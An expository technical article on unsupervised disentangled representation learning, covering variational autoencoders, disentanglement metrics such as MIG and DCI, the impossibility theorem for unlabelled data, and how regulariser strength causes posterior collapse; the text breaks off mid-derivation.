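# Inductive biases in unsupervised representation learning: regularisers, their strength, and whether they can replace labels

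## Factors of variation, variational autoencoders and how results are scored

Unsupervised representation learning trains a model to turn raw data, such as images, into a short list of numbers, without labels for what the numbers should represent. The list is called a code, or representation, and each number in it is a latent. After training, the latents sometimes match properties that a person would name, such as an object's size or colour. Researchers want codes like that because people can read them, and because changing one number then changes one thing in the picture. Since the match doesn't come from labels, much of the debate in the field is about what produces it and how far anyone can rely on it.

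### Recovering the settings of a picture generator

The question is easiest to study when the right answer is known in advance. Eastwood and Williams (2018), in *A Framework for the Quantitative Evaluation of Disentangled Representations*, used a graphics program to make 200,000 small colour images of a teapot. They varied five settings (the horizontal viewing angle, the elevation, and the amounts of red, green and blue), sampled each one independently, and held shape and lighting constant. Settings like these are called factors of variation, the underlying quantities that generate the data. The model receives the images without the settings.

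A disentangled representation is a code in which each factor has its own latent, up to order and rescaling. Order and scale are left free because nothing in a picture determines whether elevation belongs in the first latent or the fourth, or whether its unit is degrees or radians. In *Who Guards the Guardians?*, Joshi, Saulus and colleagues (2026) write the ideal code as PDz, where z is the list of true factors, D is a diagonal matrix that rescales each factor, and P is a permutation matrix that shuffles their order. If the model has more latents than factors, the spare ones should be dead, meaning they carry no information about any factor.

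This is the strict version, and no single definition is generally accepted. Most researchers share the intuition that a change in one factor should change one latent, but this is awkward for some factors, such as viewing angle. An angle runs round a circle, while a single latent usually runs along a line, so Eastwood and Williams argued that an ordinary model would have to spread the angle over several latents. They found latents that resembled its sine and cosine.

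The failure that matters most is a rotated code. Take two factors, size s and brightness b, both centred on zero. A disentangled code is simply the pair (s, b). Now rotate it by 45 degrees, so that the two latents become

u = (s + b)/√2 and v = (s − b)/√2.

The code (u, v) keeps all the information in (s, b), because s = (u + v)/√2 and b = (u − v)/√2. Any network that could draw the picture from (s, b) can draw it equally well from (u, v) after undoing the rotation. But each latent no longer matches a single factor. If only the size changes, both latents change, and raising u makes the object both bigger and brighter. If s and b are independent and follow bell curves of the same width, then u and v are also independent and follow the same bell curves, so the mixing cannot be detected from the statistics of the code. Eastwood and Williams trace this to an old problem in factor analysis. Locatello,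 Bauer and colleagues (2020) proved the much more general result, in *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, that a disentangled code cannot be distinguished from an entangled one using unlabelled data alone.

### Biases and labels

If the two codes fit the data equally well, inductive biases determine which one the model learns. An inductive bias is anything apart from the training data that makes a learner prefer one solution over others that fit equally well. The shape of the network and the kind of noise a designer adds to the latents are both inductive biases. A regulariser is a more explicit inductive bias, a term in the training loss that rewards some property of the solution other than fit. The designer sets the weight of this term, called the regularisation strength.

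The alternative is supervision, which gives the model information about the factors. A label is the true value of a factor for a particular image, such as "elevation 30 degrees". With no supervision, the model gets only images. With indirect (or weak) supervision, it also gets some information about the factors but not their values, such as pairs of images that share some settings. The next level provides a small number of labels, perhaps a hundred in a set of several hundred thousand images. With full supervision, every image has its labels, and learning the code becomes ordinary prediction. These levels are less distinct in practice, because a researcher who trains fifty models without labels and then uses labels to find the best one has used supervision at a later stage.

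### The variational autoencoder

Most of the experiments use one family of models, the variational autoencoder or VAE, which Kingma and Welling (2013), in *Auto-Encoding Variational Bayes*, introduced. An autoencoder is a pair of neural networks: an encoder that compresses the input into a code, and a decoder that tries to rebuild the input from the code. In a VAE the encoder's output for each image is a probability distribution over codes. One training step on an image x goes as follows:

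  1. The encoder takes x and outputs two numbers for each latent j, a mean μⱼ and a standard deviation σⱼ.

  2. The program draws a random number εⱼ from a standard bell curve (mean 0, standard deviation 1) for each latent, and sets zⱼ = μⱼ + σⱼεⱼ. These sampled values form z.

  3. The decoder takes z and outputs a distribution over images. For black-and-white images this is a probability, for each pixel, that the pixel is white.

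  4. The program computes the objective and adjusts both networks slightly to raise it.

Step 2 puts all the randomness in ε, which does not depend on either network, so that the training algorithm can work out how a small change in μ or σ would affect the result. Because each latent gets its own noise, researchers call the encoder's distribution a diagonal posterior.

The objective in step 4 is the evidence lower bound, or ELBO:

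ELBO(x) = E[log p(x|z)] − KL( q(z|x) ‖ p(z) )

The first part is the reconstruction term. It is the log-probability that the decoder gives to the original image, averaged over the random draws of z, and it is high when the rebuilt picture resembles the input. The second part is the KL term. Here q(z|x) is the encoder's distribution for this image, p(z) is the prior (a fixed distribution, normally a standard bell curve for every latent independently), and the KL divergence measures how far the first is from the second. It is zero when they coincide and positive otherwise. With bell curves it has an exact formula:

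KL = ½ Σⱼ (μⱼ² + σⱼ² − 1 − log σⱼ²)

A latent with μ = 0 and σ = 1 for every image adds nothing to the KL term, but its sampled value is pure noise and gives the decoder no information about the input. This is called posterior collapse. A latent with μ = 2 and σ = 0.1 places the image precisely, but adds ½(4 + 0.01 − 1 + 4.61), or about 3.8, to the KL term. So a latent stays informative only if it improves the reconstruction by more than it adds to the KL term. Kingma and Welling describe the KL term as a regulariser, and multiplying it by a weight β gives the β-VAE.

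The name "evidence lower bound" comes from where the formula starts. The aim is a model that gives high probability p(x) to the real data, and this probability is the "evidence". Computing it directly would mean adding up over every possible code, which is infeasible with a neural network as decoder. The derivation in *An Introduction to Variational Autoencoders* (2019) gets round this in a few lines. Write p(x) as p(x,z)/p(z|x), multiply top and bottom by q(z|x), take logs, and average over codes from the encoder. The result splits in two:

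log p(x) = ELBO(x) + KL( q(z|x) ‖ p(z|x) )

The last term is the gap between the encoder's distribution and the exact distribution of codes given the image. It cannot be negative, so the ELBO never exceeds log p(x). Raising the ELBO therefore raises a lower bound on the probability of the data and brings the encoder closer to the exact distribution. This argument does not involve factors of variation, so a disentangled code from a VAE would be a by-product.

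After training, researchers usually discard the noise and use the vector of means μ as the code for an image. Locatello and colleagues did the same, with ten latents in every model. The scores below are for the means unless stated otherwise.

### The test images

Scoring a code against the true factors requires images whose factors somebody has recorded. Five collections recur:

  - dSprites, from Matthey, Higgins and colleagues (2017), in *dSprites*, has 737,280 images of a flat white shape. There are three shapes (square, ellipse, heart), six sizes, 40 orientations, and 32 positions along each axis, with every combination present exactly once.

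  - Shapes3D, from Burgess and Kim (2018), in *3D Shapes Dataset*, has 480,000 rendered scenes of a solid object against a floor and a wall. Its six factors are floor colour, wall colour, object colour, scale, shape and orientation.

  - Cars3D has rendered images of many car models, from different heights and angles.

  - SmallNORB has photographs of toys, with the toy's category, the camera's height and angle, and the lighting as factors. Of the collections that Locatello and colleagues tested, it seemed the hardest to reconstruct.

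  - MPI3D has photographs of a robotic arm with a small object.

Locatello and colleagues also made harder versions of dSprites, with random colours, noisy backgrounds, or patches of Munch's painting *The Scream* behind the shape. Their models did not capture the shape at all in the *Scream* version.

These images are simple, and in dSprites and Shapes3D the factors are also perfectly independent because every combination occurs once, unlike in real photographs. According to *Towards a Unified Representation Evaluation Framework Beyond Downstream Tasks* (2025), the strict definition of disentanglement often applies only to toy data with predefined factors. A good score on these datasets is therefore weak evidence that a method will work on messier data, though a failure is a fairly bad sign.

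### Two scores: MIG and DCI disentanglement

Eastwood and Williams complained in 2018 that researchers still mostly judged codes by eye, changing one latent at a time and looking at what changed in the decoder's images. Several numerical scores appeared around then, and later studies mainly use two of them.

The mutual information gap, or MIG, comes from Chen, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Isolating Sources of Disentanglement in VAEs*. Mutual information, written I, is the amount by which knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another, and entropy, written H, is the total uncertainty to begin with. For each factor, MIG takes the latent with the most information about it, subtracts the information in the runner-up, and divides by the factor's entropy. The score is the average over all K factors:

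MIG = (1/K) Σₖ [ I(best latent; factor k) − I(second-best latent; factor k) ] / H(factor k)

Suppose size takes eight equally likely values, so its entropy is 3 bits. The best latent holds 2.4 bits about size and the next best holds 0.3, which gives (2.4 − 0.3)/3 = 0.7. Shape takes four equally likely values, so its entropy is 2 bits. The best latent holds 1.2 bits about shape and the next best holds 1.0, which gives (1.2 − 1.0)/2 = 0.1. The MIG of this code is the average, 0.4. Without subtracting the second-best latent, the average would be 0.7. Chen and colleagues included the subtraction to penalise rotated codes, where two latents each hold a fair amount of information about the same factor. When the size and brightness code is rotated by 45 degrees, u and v hold equal information about size and equal information about brightness, so MIG is exactly zero.

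For this calculation, Chen and colleagues used the sampled latents, while Locatello and colleagues used the means and estimated the information by sorting each latent's values over 10,000 images into 20 bins.

Eastwood and Williams proposed DCI disentanglement together with two companion scores, completeness and informativeness. To compute it, one trains a separate predictor for each factor, with the code as input, and records how heavily the predictor relies on each latent. Each latent's score is one minus the entropy of how its importance divides among the factors, so a latent that matters for only one factor gets 1 and a latent that matters equally for all of them gets 0. With two factors, a latent whose importance divides 90 to 10 gets only about 0.53. The final score averages over latents, weighted by how much each contributes to prediction overall, so dead latents hardly count.

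Completeness does the same from the other side, measuring how far each factor depends on a single latent. Informativeness is the predictors' error.

Both MIG and DCI disentanglement need the true value of every factor for thousands of images. Locatello and colleagues fitted the DCI predictors on 10,000 labelled images and tested them on another 5,000. When they recomputed the scores with only 100 labelled images, the rankings of models became much less stable. Researchers therefore need many labels to find out whether an unsupervised disentanglement method worked, even when training used none.

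### When the scores disagree

MIG compares latents within each factor, and DCI disentanglement compares factors within each latent, so a code can score perfectly on one and zero on the other. If a code stores the viewing angle as a sine in one latent and a cosine in another, each latent concerns one factor, so DCI disentanglement is perfect. But the two latents hold equal information about the angle, so its MIG is zero. Conversely, if one latent with four distinct levels records two yes-or-no factors and the other latents are empty, MIG is 1 and DCI disentanglement is 0. *Measuring Disentanglement* (2020), a review of the metrics, also points out that MIG does not penalise a latent for holding more than one factor.

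Something similar happens with trained models too. Locatello and colleagues picked two models trained on Shapes3D, a FactorVAE and a DIP-VAE-I, whose pictures looked about equally disentangled as one latent varied at a time. Both are VAEs with an added regulariser.

| Model | MIG | DCI disentanglement |
|---|---|---|
| FactorVAE | 0.66 | 0.77 |
| DIP-VAE-I | 0.33 | 0.94 |

The first model scores twice as high on MIG, but the second scores clearly higher on DCI disentanglement. Locatello and colleagues thought the second arguably looked cleaner. The scores are not arbitrary, though. Across all the dSprites models, MIG and DCI disentanglement agreed more closely than any other pair of scores, so large differences between groups of models would probably hold under a different metric. Small differences, or differences between two individual models, may not. Locatello and colleagues recommend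 summarising the way DCI does, ideally with two separate estimates of how latents relate to factors.

The choice of predictor also affects the DCI score. With a linear predictor, Eastwood and Williams gave a plain VAE 0.67 and a β-VAE 0.66 on the teapots. With random forests, which can pick up curved relationships, the same codes scored 0.86 and 0.90, reversing the ranking. *A Multi-Level Causal Intervention Framework for Mechanistic Interpretability in Variational Autoencoders* (2025) applied five evaluation methods to the same VAEs on Shapes3D and also found conflicting results, though from only three training runs per model.

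Joshi and colleagues instead built codes by hand, without training, so any wrong score had to come from the metric. In one test, they added latents to a code that mixes the factors linearly. DCI disentanglement rose from about 0.42 with 1.5 latents per factor to about 0.80 with ten, although the factors stayed mixed. With two latents per factor, roughly the ratio for a ten-latent VAE on these image sets, all the metrics they tested still separated mixed codes from clean ones.

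They also examined the mean correlation coefficient (MCC), which is common in theoretical work on recovering factors. It pairs each factor with one latent and averages the correlations. When the factors are strongly correlated, MCC approaches 1 even for a mixed code, and pure noise scored 0.83 when there were half as many latents as samples. Joshi and colleagues consider MCC unreliable above about one latent for every ten samples. Ten latents scored on 10,000 images are well below that ratio, but a language model with 4,096 numbers in its internal state, scored on a few hundred samples, is far above it.

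## Why unlabelled data alone cannot pick out the factors

The rotated code for size and brightness relied on a special property of bell curves: rotating two independent ones of equal width gives two independent bell curves. Factors with other distributions avoid this problem when the mixture is linear. In a linear mixture, each observed number is a weighted sum of the factors, roughly as when several microphones record several people talking at once. If the factors are independent and at most one follows a bell curve, the observed numbers determine the factors up to order and scale. *Identifiability of latent-variable and structural-equation models* (Hyvärinen, Khemakhem and Monti, 2023) traces the proof to the 1950s. Independent component analysis (ICA) relies on this result.

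But pictures are not weighted sums of size and brightness, and the decoder in a VAE is a neural network that can transform its input in almost any way, so choosing non-Gaussian factors no longer helps.

### Theorem 1

Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2019), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, the first version of *A Sober Look*, state this as their Theorem 1. Take two or more factors z that are independent of each other and have a probability density. Then there are infinitely many one-to-one functions f, each taking the set of possible factor values onto itself, such that:

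  - f(z) has exactly the same distribution as z, and
  - ∂fᵢ/∂zⱼ ≠ 0 for every i and j, at almost every point.

Under the second condition, a small change in any one factor changes every coordinate of f(z), so the new latents are completely entangled with the old ones.

Let G be the generator that turns factors z into a picture, and let Ĝ be a second generator that takes the new latents f(z), undoes f, and then applies G. Ĝ produces the same picture from f(z) as G does from z. Since f(z) and z have the same distribution, any given picture is equally likely under both generators.

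Two programmers could each publish a set of images. The first draws a size and a brightness at random and renders them with G. The second draws two numbers from the same distributions, renders them with Ĝ, and regards those two numbers as the factors. The images have the same distribution in both cases, so a method given only images has no basis for treating them differently. If its code is disentangled for the first programmer, it is entangled for the second, so the method must fail for at least one of them.

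### The construction with two factors

The proof builds f explicitly. Let s and b be independent and uniform between 0 and 1, so that no rotation of the square leaves their distribution unchanged except by quarter turns. The map has three steps:

  1. Turn each factor into a bell-curve value with the inverse normal distribution function. A factor of 0.9 becomes 1.28, because 90% of a standard bell curve lies below 1.28. A factor of 0.5 becomes 0.

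  2. Rotate the two values by 45 degrees, with the same formulas as before: add them and divide by √2 for the first, subtract them and divide by √2 for the second. (Strictly this also flips one axis, which makes no difference.)

  3. Apply the normal distribution function to each result, which brings both numbers back between 0 and 1.

| True factors (s, b) | After step 1 | After step 2 | New latents |
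|---|---|---|---|
| (0.5, 0.5) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0.50, 0.50) |
| (0.9, 0.5) | (1.28, 0) | (0.91, 0.91) | (0.82, 0.82) |
| (0.5, 0.9) | (0, 1.28) | (0.91, −0.91) | (0.82, 0.18) |
| (0.9, 0.9) | (1.28, 1.28) | (1.81, 0) | (0.97, 0.50) |

The centre does not move. Raising only s from 0.5 to 0.9 raises both new latents from 0.50 to 0.82, and raising only b moves them in opposite directions.

f(s, b) has the same distribution as (s, b). After step 1, the two numbers independently follow standard bell curves, so their joint density is proportional to exp(−r²/2), where r is the distance from the origin. Rotation doesn't change r, so after step 2 the pair has the same density and the two numbers are still independent. Step 3 reverses step 1, so it gives two independent uniform numbers again. A plot of a million points (s, b) and a plot of a million points f(s, b) would both show an evenly filled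 square.

Any angle that isn't a multiple of 90 degrees works as well as 45, so there are infinitely many such maps. With more factors, the rotation (or reflection) matrix must have no zero entries, since a zero could leave some latent unaffected by some factor. Locatello and colleagues use A = I − 2vvᵀ, where v is a vector of length 1 whose first entry is √α and whose other entries are all equal. Each α between 0 and 0.5 gives a different map. If the factors aren't uniform, the proof first applies each factor's own distribution function to make it uniform, then undoes this at the end.

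The theorem requires factors with a density, so it does not cover dSprites, whose factors take a limited number of values. Much the same problem arises there, though, because every combination of factor values is equally likely. Any reshuffling of the combinations therefore leaves the distribution unchanged, including reshufflings that thoroughly mix the factors.

### Older versions of the result

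ICA researchers already knew of this difficulty. Hyvärinen and colleagues credit the French mathematician Georges Darmois with the basic counterexample, from 1952. People's heights and weights can illustrate it. Let the first component be a person's height, and let the second be their rank by weight, from 0 to 1, among people of exactly that height. The rank is uniform at every height, so it is independent of height, and the two components together determine the weight. One could equally start with weight and rank people by height, or start with some formula that combines the two. Every choice gives a pair of independent components that explains the data perfectly.

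Hyvärinen and Pajunen generalised this in 1999 to nonlinear ICA, in which the mixing can be any smooth invertible function. *Variational Autoencoders and Nonlinear ICA* (Khemakhem, Kingma and colleagues, 2020) restates their theorem that any list of random quantities, whatever their joint distribution, can be transformed into independent variables that each follow a standard bell curve, with the first new variable a stretched version of the first original quantity. Since one can scramble the list in any way before applying the theorem, almost anything can come first and count as an "independent component". Khemakhem and colleagues point out that it could even be one of the raw observed variables, a result they call absurd. In *Publications*, an annotated list on his website, Hyvärinen describes the solution as "highly non-unique" when the data have no temporal structure.

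Gresele, von Kügelgen and colleagues (2021) add in *Independent mechanism analysis, a new concept?* that Darmois's construction gives independent components even when the true factors are dependent. So a code with independent latents is not evidence that the factors were independent, or that the code has recovered them.

Researchers in causal inference had their own reason not to be surprised, since infinitely many processes could produce any given distribution of observations, and any of them could be the real one. Hyvärinen and colleagues illustrate this with two correlated, normally distributed variables of equal variance. A model in which the first causes the second fits exactly as well as one in which the second causes the first, with the same coefficient and the same share of variance explained.

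Locatello and colleagues acknowledge this and call their result perhaps unsurprising. They claim two things as new: they explicitly construct two sets of latents that are completely entangled with each other, and their construction works even for distributions without rotational symmetry, such as the uniform. Hyvärinen and colleagues describe the theorem as a slight variation on Darmois. That seems mathematically fair, but the theorem was still worth stating because, according to Khemakhem and colleagues, the work on disentangling with VAEs had no proofs or guarantees that a model would recover its latents.

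Theorem 1 covers only independent factors, though Locatello and colleagues expected it to extend to dependent ones. Khemakhem and colleagues extended it by using the 1999 theorem to turn dependent factors into independent ones with bell-curve distributions, rotating these, and transforming them back. So replacing the VAE's bell-curve prior with a more elaborate one doesn't remove the ambiguity if the prior is the same for every image.

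### Why more images do not help

A larger data set gives a better estimate of p(x), the probability of each image. Since the two programmers' generators share the same p(x), even a perfect estimate would not tell them apart. *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (Locatello, Bauer and colleagues, 2020) contrasts this with supervised learning. With labels, even a k-nearest-neighbours classifier, which copies the labels of the most similar training examples, becomes as accurate as possible in the limit of infinite data. Without labels or biases, there is no such guarantee, however much data is available.

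The missing property is identifiability, which means that the observed distribution determines the latents up to harmless changes such as order and scale. Hyvärinen and colleagues stress that identifiability is a property of the model and does not depend on the estimation method. In their example, a program simulates a coin flip by drawing a number from a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, and reports heads if the number is zero or more. The probability of heads depends only on μ/σ, so μ = 1, σ = 1 and μ = 2, σ = 2 both give heads 84% of the time. A million flips would give a very precise estimate of that probability, but no way to tell whether μ was 1 or 2.

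A bigger network or longer training does not help pick out the factors either, if it only makes the data more probable under the model. The ELBO, however, also depends on the gap between the encoder's distribution and the exact posterior. When the encoder adds independent noise to each latent, that gap can be smaller for one code than for another. So a VAE can have an inductive bias towards z over f(z), or the reverse, even though the two explain the images equally well.

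### A bias in the model and a bias in the data

Locatello and colleagues conclude that learning a disentangled code requires a bias in both the model and the data. The model's bias makes training settle on one of infinitely many solutions. The data's bias must match it, meaning that the process that generated the data is of the kind the model's bias favours. Without that match, a strongly biased model would produce the same wrong code every time, and this consistency could be mistaken for success.

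*Unsupervised Disentanglement Without Compromises* (Simon, Frossard and De Vleeschouwer, 2026) illustrates the second requirement with a ball on a field. Two latents should describe the ball's position, either as x and y or as the distance and angle from a fixed point. If the ball is equally likely to be anywhere on a rectangular field, x and y are independent but the distance and angle are not, so a preference for independent latents favours x and y. On a circular field, the same preference favours the distance and angle from the centre. These are independent there, whereas x and y are not, because a ball at the far left edge must be about halfway between top and bottom. If the program that placed the ball used x and y, the preference now leads the model away from the true factors.

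Even on the rectangular field, independence rules out the distance and angle but not f(x, y), the scrambled version from the table, because its two numbers are also independent. Any penalty that depends only on how the latents are distributed over the whole data set gives z and f(z) the same value. For example, total correlation, which measures how far the latents are from independent, is zero for both. If a model trained with such a penalty finds the factors, some other preference must have helped, perhaps the form of the encoder's noise or the kinds of function that the network learns easily.

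### What the theorem leaves open

Theorem 1 allows arbitrary generators, so it guarantees that the scrambled generator Ĝ exists, but Ĝ may be a much more complicated function than G. In the table, raising s from 0.5 to 0.9 moves the new latents by (0.32, 0.32) when b is 0.5, and by (0.15, 0.32) when b is 0.9. If G responds evenly to its inputs, Ĝ has to undo this unevenness to generate its output. A bias towards simpler generators could therefore favour G, and Locatello and colleagues accept that real generators may have structure of this sort that a well-chosen bias could exploit.

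Linear ICA, which allows only linear generators, is the clearest example. If the factors are uniform, Ĝ is not linear and is excluded. If they are Gaussian, f is a rotation, so Ĝ is also linear and the ambiguity returns. Whether the theorem applies therefore depends on whether the permitted class of generators contains the scrambled version as well as the true one.

More recent proofs that factors can be recovered without labels, including those of Simon and colleagues and of Matthes, Han and Shen (2025) in *Mechanistic Independence*, restrict how factors may act on the data. Simon and colleagues present their proof as a challenge to the impossibility result, but the two are compatible, because their proof restricts the generator and the impossibility theorem does not. The disagreement is over whether the restrictions hold for real images, which no theorem about arbitrary generators can settle.

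The argument also assumes that the images are observed separately, in no particular order and with no accompanying data. Consecutive video frames, or a second observed variable such as the time of recording, provide information that p(x) does not contain. The theorem also does not establish how often an actual VAE, with its particular encoder and training procedure, learns f(z) instead of the factors z. Locatello and colleagues trained more than 12,000 models to find out.

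## What the regularisers penalise and what changes with their strength

Locatello and colleagues compared six methods, each a VAE that either changes the weight on the KL term or adds another penalty. All six used the same network, so differences between them came from the penalty, its strength and chance. They trained each method at six strengths with 50 random seeds per strength, for a total of 1,800 models on each image dataset.

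### Weighting the whole KL term

The β-VAE, which Higgins and colleagues introduced in 2017, maximises

E[log p(x|z)] − β KL( q(z|x) ‖ p(z) )

averaged over the images. With β = 1 this is the ordinary ELBO. Higgins and colleagues proposed setting β above 1. The prior treats the latents as independent, so an encoder that stays closer to the prior should produce more independent latents. A heavier KL term also limits how much information the code can hold, which was supposed to encourage disentanglement. Chen and colleagues complained that this did not explain why single latents would end up controlling single factors.

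The AnnealedVAE, from Burgess and colleagues, replaces the KL term with a target:

E[log p(x|z)] − γ | KL( q(z|x) ‖ p(z) ) − C |

Here γ is a weight and C is the amount of KL the model may use. Training starts with C at zero, where the code can hold nothing, and raises it gradually until the reconstructions are good. Burgess and colleagues argued that a code with very little capacity is best used to encode whichever factor most improves the reconstruction. As the capacity grows, the latents should pick up the factors one at a time.

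### What the KL term contains

Chen and colleagues showed that the KL term is a sum of three quantities, and that β multiplies all of them. The derivation needs the aggregated posterior q(z), the distribution of codes that results from picking a training image at random, encoding it and sampling. The KL term averages the logarithm of q(z|x)/p(z). Multiply the top and bottom of that ratio by q(z), and again by the product of the separate distributions q(zⱼ) of each latent:

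q(z|x)/p(z) = [ q(z|x) / q(z) ] × [ q(z) / Πⱼ q(zⱼ) ] × [ Πⱼ q(zⱼ) / p(z) ]

The logarithm turns the product into a sum. Because the prior is itself a product over latents, the last ratio splits into one piece per latent. Averaging over images and codes gives

average KL = I(x; z) + KL( q(z) ‖ Πⱼ q(zⱼ) ) + Σⱼ KL( q(zⱼ) ‖ p(zⱼ) )

  - I(x; z) is the mutual information between image and code, or how much the code reveals about which image it came from.
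  - KL( q(z) ‖ Πⱼ q(zⱼ) ) is the total correlation, which is zero when the latents are independent over the whole data set.
  - The last sum is a per-latent KL, which measures how far each latent's overall distribution is from the prior's bell curve.

Suppose two latents each follow a standard normal distribution over the data set but have a correlation of 0.6. Their per-latent KL is zero, and their total correlation is −½ log(1 − 0.36), or about 0.22.

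Raising β in a β-VAE increases the penalty on dependence between the latents, but it also penalises the information they carry about the image more heavily.

### Penalising only the dependence between latents

Kim and Mnih, who proposed the FactorVAE, argued that penalising the mutual information is neither necessary nor desirable. Their objective keeps the ELBO and adds a penalty on total correlation alone:

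ELBO − γ KL( q(z) ‖ Πⱼ q(zⱼ) )

Chen and colleagues reached the same idea independently with the β-TCVAE. They gave each part of the KL term its own weight, α for mutual information, β for total correlation and γ for the per-latent KL, then fixed α = γ = 1 and varied only β. *Variational Mutual Information Maximization Framework for VAE Latent Codes* (2020) points out that this is the FactorVAE objective with FactorVAE's γ equal to β − 1, so a β-TCVAE with β = 6 and a FactorVAE with γ = 5 have the same objective.

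They differ in how they estimate the total correlation, which is awkward because q(z) depends on every image in the data set and a training step uses only a small batch. The FactorVAE trains an additional network, a discriminator, to tell real codes from codes whose latents have been shuffled between images. If the latents are independent, shuffling changes nothing and the discriminator can only guess. The β-TCVAE uses a formula. A sampled code z is very likely under the image it came from and very unlikely under almost any other, so a plain average over a random batch would usually miss the one image that matters and come out too low. Chen and colleagues always include that image and adjust the weights to compensate. With N training images and M images in the batch, the estimate is

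E[log q(z)] ≈ (1/M) Σᵢ log [ (1/(NM)) Σⱼ q( z(nᵢ) | nⱼ ) ]

where z(nᵢ) is a code sampled from image nᵢ. The result is still biased, but it needs no second network and no extra settings.

On dSprites and rendered faces, Chen and colleagues found that the β-TCVAE gave a better trade-off between the ELBO and MIG than the β-VAE. They chose β = 4 for the β-VAE and β = 6 for the β-TCVAE. At high β, the β-VAE's penalty on mutual information made the latents less useful. But removing that penalty (α = 0) made no significant difference, so an ordinary weight on mutual information seems harmless. On rendered chairs, the β-VAE learned viewing angle, size, leg style and backrest, and the β-TCVAE also learned material and the rotation of swivel legs. About half of the β-TCVAE's training runs could still score poorly.

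They also reported a strong negative relation between total correlation and MIG, averaged over 40 random starts at each β. This doesn't show that independence causes disentanglement, because the scrambled code from Theorem 1 also has independent latents. The penalty may rule out some bad codes, while another bias determines which of the remaining codes is learned.

### Matching covariances

The DIP-VAE, from Kumar and colleagues, starts from the claim that a disentangled generative model needs a disentangled prior, and tries to make the aggregated posterior match it. Since the KL divergence between the two is intractable, Kumar and colleagues matched only the covariances. The covariance matrix holds the variance of each latent on its diagonal and the covariance of each pair elsewhere, and for the prior it is the identity matrix. The DIP-VAE-I objective is

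ELBO − λ₁ Σ (i≠j) Cov[μ]ᵢⱼ² − λ₂ Σᵢ ( Cov[μ]ᵢᵢ − 1 )²

where μ is the vector of means that the encoder outputs. The DIP-VAE-II objective is the same with the sampled code z in place of μ.

DIP-VAE-I and DIP-VAE-II penalise the same pairwise covariances, because the encoder adds independent noise to each latent and sampling therefore raises only the diagonal entries of the covariance matrix. They differ in how they treat the variances. DIP-VAE-I requires the means to have variance 1, while DIP-VAE-II lets the noise make up part of that variance.

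| Method | Strength setting | What the setting weights |
|---|---|---|
| β-VAE | β | Mutual information, total correlation and per-latent KL, all equally |
| AnnealedVAE | C (with γ fixed) | The distance of the whole KL term from a target |
| FactorVAE | γ | Total correlation |
| β-TCVAE | β | Total correlation |
| DIP-VAE-I | λ₁, λ₂ | Covariances of the means |
| DIP-VAE-II | λ₁, λ₂ | Covariances of the sampled latents |

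### When a latent switches off

In *Don't Blame the ELBO! A Linear VAE Perspective on Posterior Collapse*, Lucas, Tucker and colleagues (2019) solved exactly the case where the encoder and decoder are both linear. The decoder multiplies the latents by a matrix and adds Gaussian noise with the same variance s in every direction. With optimal parameters, this VAE recovers the principal components, the uncorrelated directions along which the data vary most, and uses one latent for each.

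Take data with three such directions, of variance 9, 4 and 1, and fix s at 0.5. Let V be the variance of the data along a direction and D the average squared error that the model leaves there. A latent that brings the error down to D must carry at least ½ log(V/D) of information, and the linear VAE achieves this minimum. So the loss for one direction is

D/(2s) + β · ½ log(V/D)

The first part grows with the error and the second shrinks with it. The slope is zero at D = βs. If βs is larger than V, the best option is to leave the whole variance unexplained, so the latent collapses. A latent therefore stays active only if its direction has variance above βs, which is 0.5β here. The table gives information in nats, which are based on natural logarithms.

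| β | Threshold βs | Error left in the three directions | Information in the three latents | Active latents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 1.45, 1.04, 0.35 | 3 |
| 4 | 2 | 2, 2, 1 | 0.75, 0.35, 0 | 2 |
| 10 | 5 | 5, 4, 1 | 0.29, 0, 0 | 1 |
| 18 | 9 | 9, 4, 1 | 0, 0, 0 | 0 |

The AnnealedVAE's idea of learning factors one at a time also works here. As C rises from zero, only the first latent carries information until C reaches about 0.41 nats. The second then starts to carry information, and the third does so at about 1.79 nats. The order depends entirely on variance, which in images means pixel variance, so a factor that changes few pixels is likely to disappear first, however important it is to a person.

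β and s appear only as a product. β = 4 with s = 0.5 gives the same code as β = 1 with s = 2. Lucas and colleagues make the corresponding point for deep VAEs with bell-curve noise, where for any β one can find a noise variance and a learning rate that produce identical updates to the network. A value such as β = 4 therefore means little until one knows the noise variance, or equivalently how the reconstruction loss is scaled.

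In this example, the active latents follow the prior exactly at the optimum, so total correlation and per-latent KL are both zero. The whole KL term is mutual information, and a larger β can only remove information. A β-TCVAE would keep all three latents at any β, because it would add weight only to total correlation, which is already zero. This is a decent argument for weighting total correlation separately, but it doesn't show that doing so improves disentanglement.

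Wang and Ziyin (2022), in *Posterior Collapse of a Linear Latent Variable Model*, proved the same threshold with β included for a broader class of linear models, including ones that predict something other than their own input. They traced the collapse to the part of the KL term that penalises the encoder's means, and found that changing the width of the prior does not affect the collapse. Ichikawa and Hukushima (2023), in *High-dimensional Asymptotics of VAEs*, found that past a threshold in β the collapse is inevitable for any data set size. In *Learning Dynamics in Linear VAE* (2023), they found that past the threshold the collapsed state is the only stable end point of training.

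Deep networks behave similarly, though less consistently. Lucas and colleagues trained VAEs with 200 latents on handwritten digits and counted a latent as collapsed if its KL was below 0.01 for at least 99% of the images. About 90% of the latents collapsed with s fixed at 10, 27% at s = 1, 3% at s = 0.1 and none at s = 0.01. On photographs of faces, the shares at the same four values of s were 81%, 3%, 33% and zero.

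### Learning the decoder noise as well

A fixed s that is too large causes collapse, so Lucas and colleagues recommended letting the model learn s. However, the amount of collapse in their digit models still depended on the starting value of s. When s started at 10, 74% of latents collapsed, and when it started at 0.01, only 23% did, although s ended up between 1.1 and 1.4 in both cases. Wang and Ziyin showed that even in the linear model, learning s does not guarantee that latents stay active.

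Collapse is much worse when the decoder learns a full noise covariance, with a separate noise variance for every direction. Vu, Wan and Wei (2026), in *Mutual Information Collapse Explains Disentanglement Failure in β-VAEs*, proved that a linear β-VAE of this kind collapses for every β above 1, even in directions with large variance.

The reason is short. With its own noise variance s, a direction contributes D/(2s) + ½ log s to the reconstruction loss. The best s is D itself, which leaves ½ log D plus a constant. Adding the KL part, β · ½ log(V/D), and switching the sign so that higher is better gives

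objective for one direction = ½(β − 1) log D + constant

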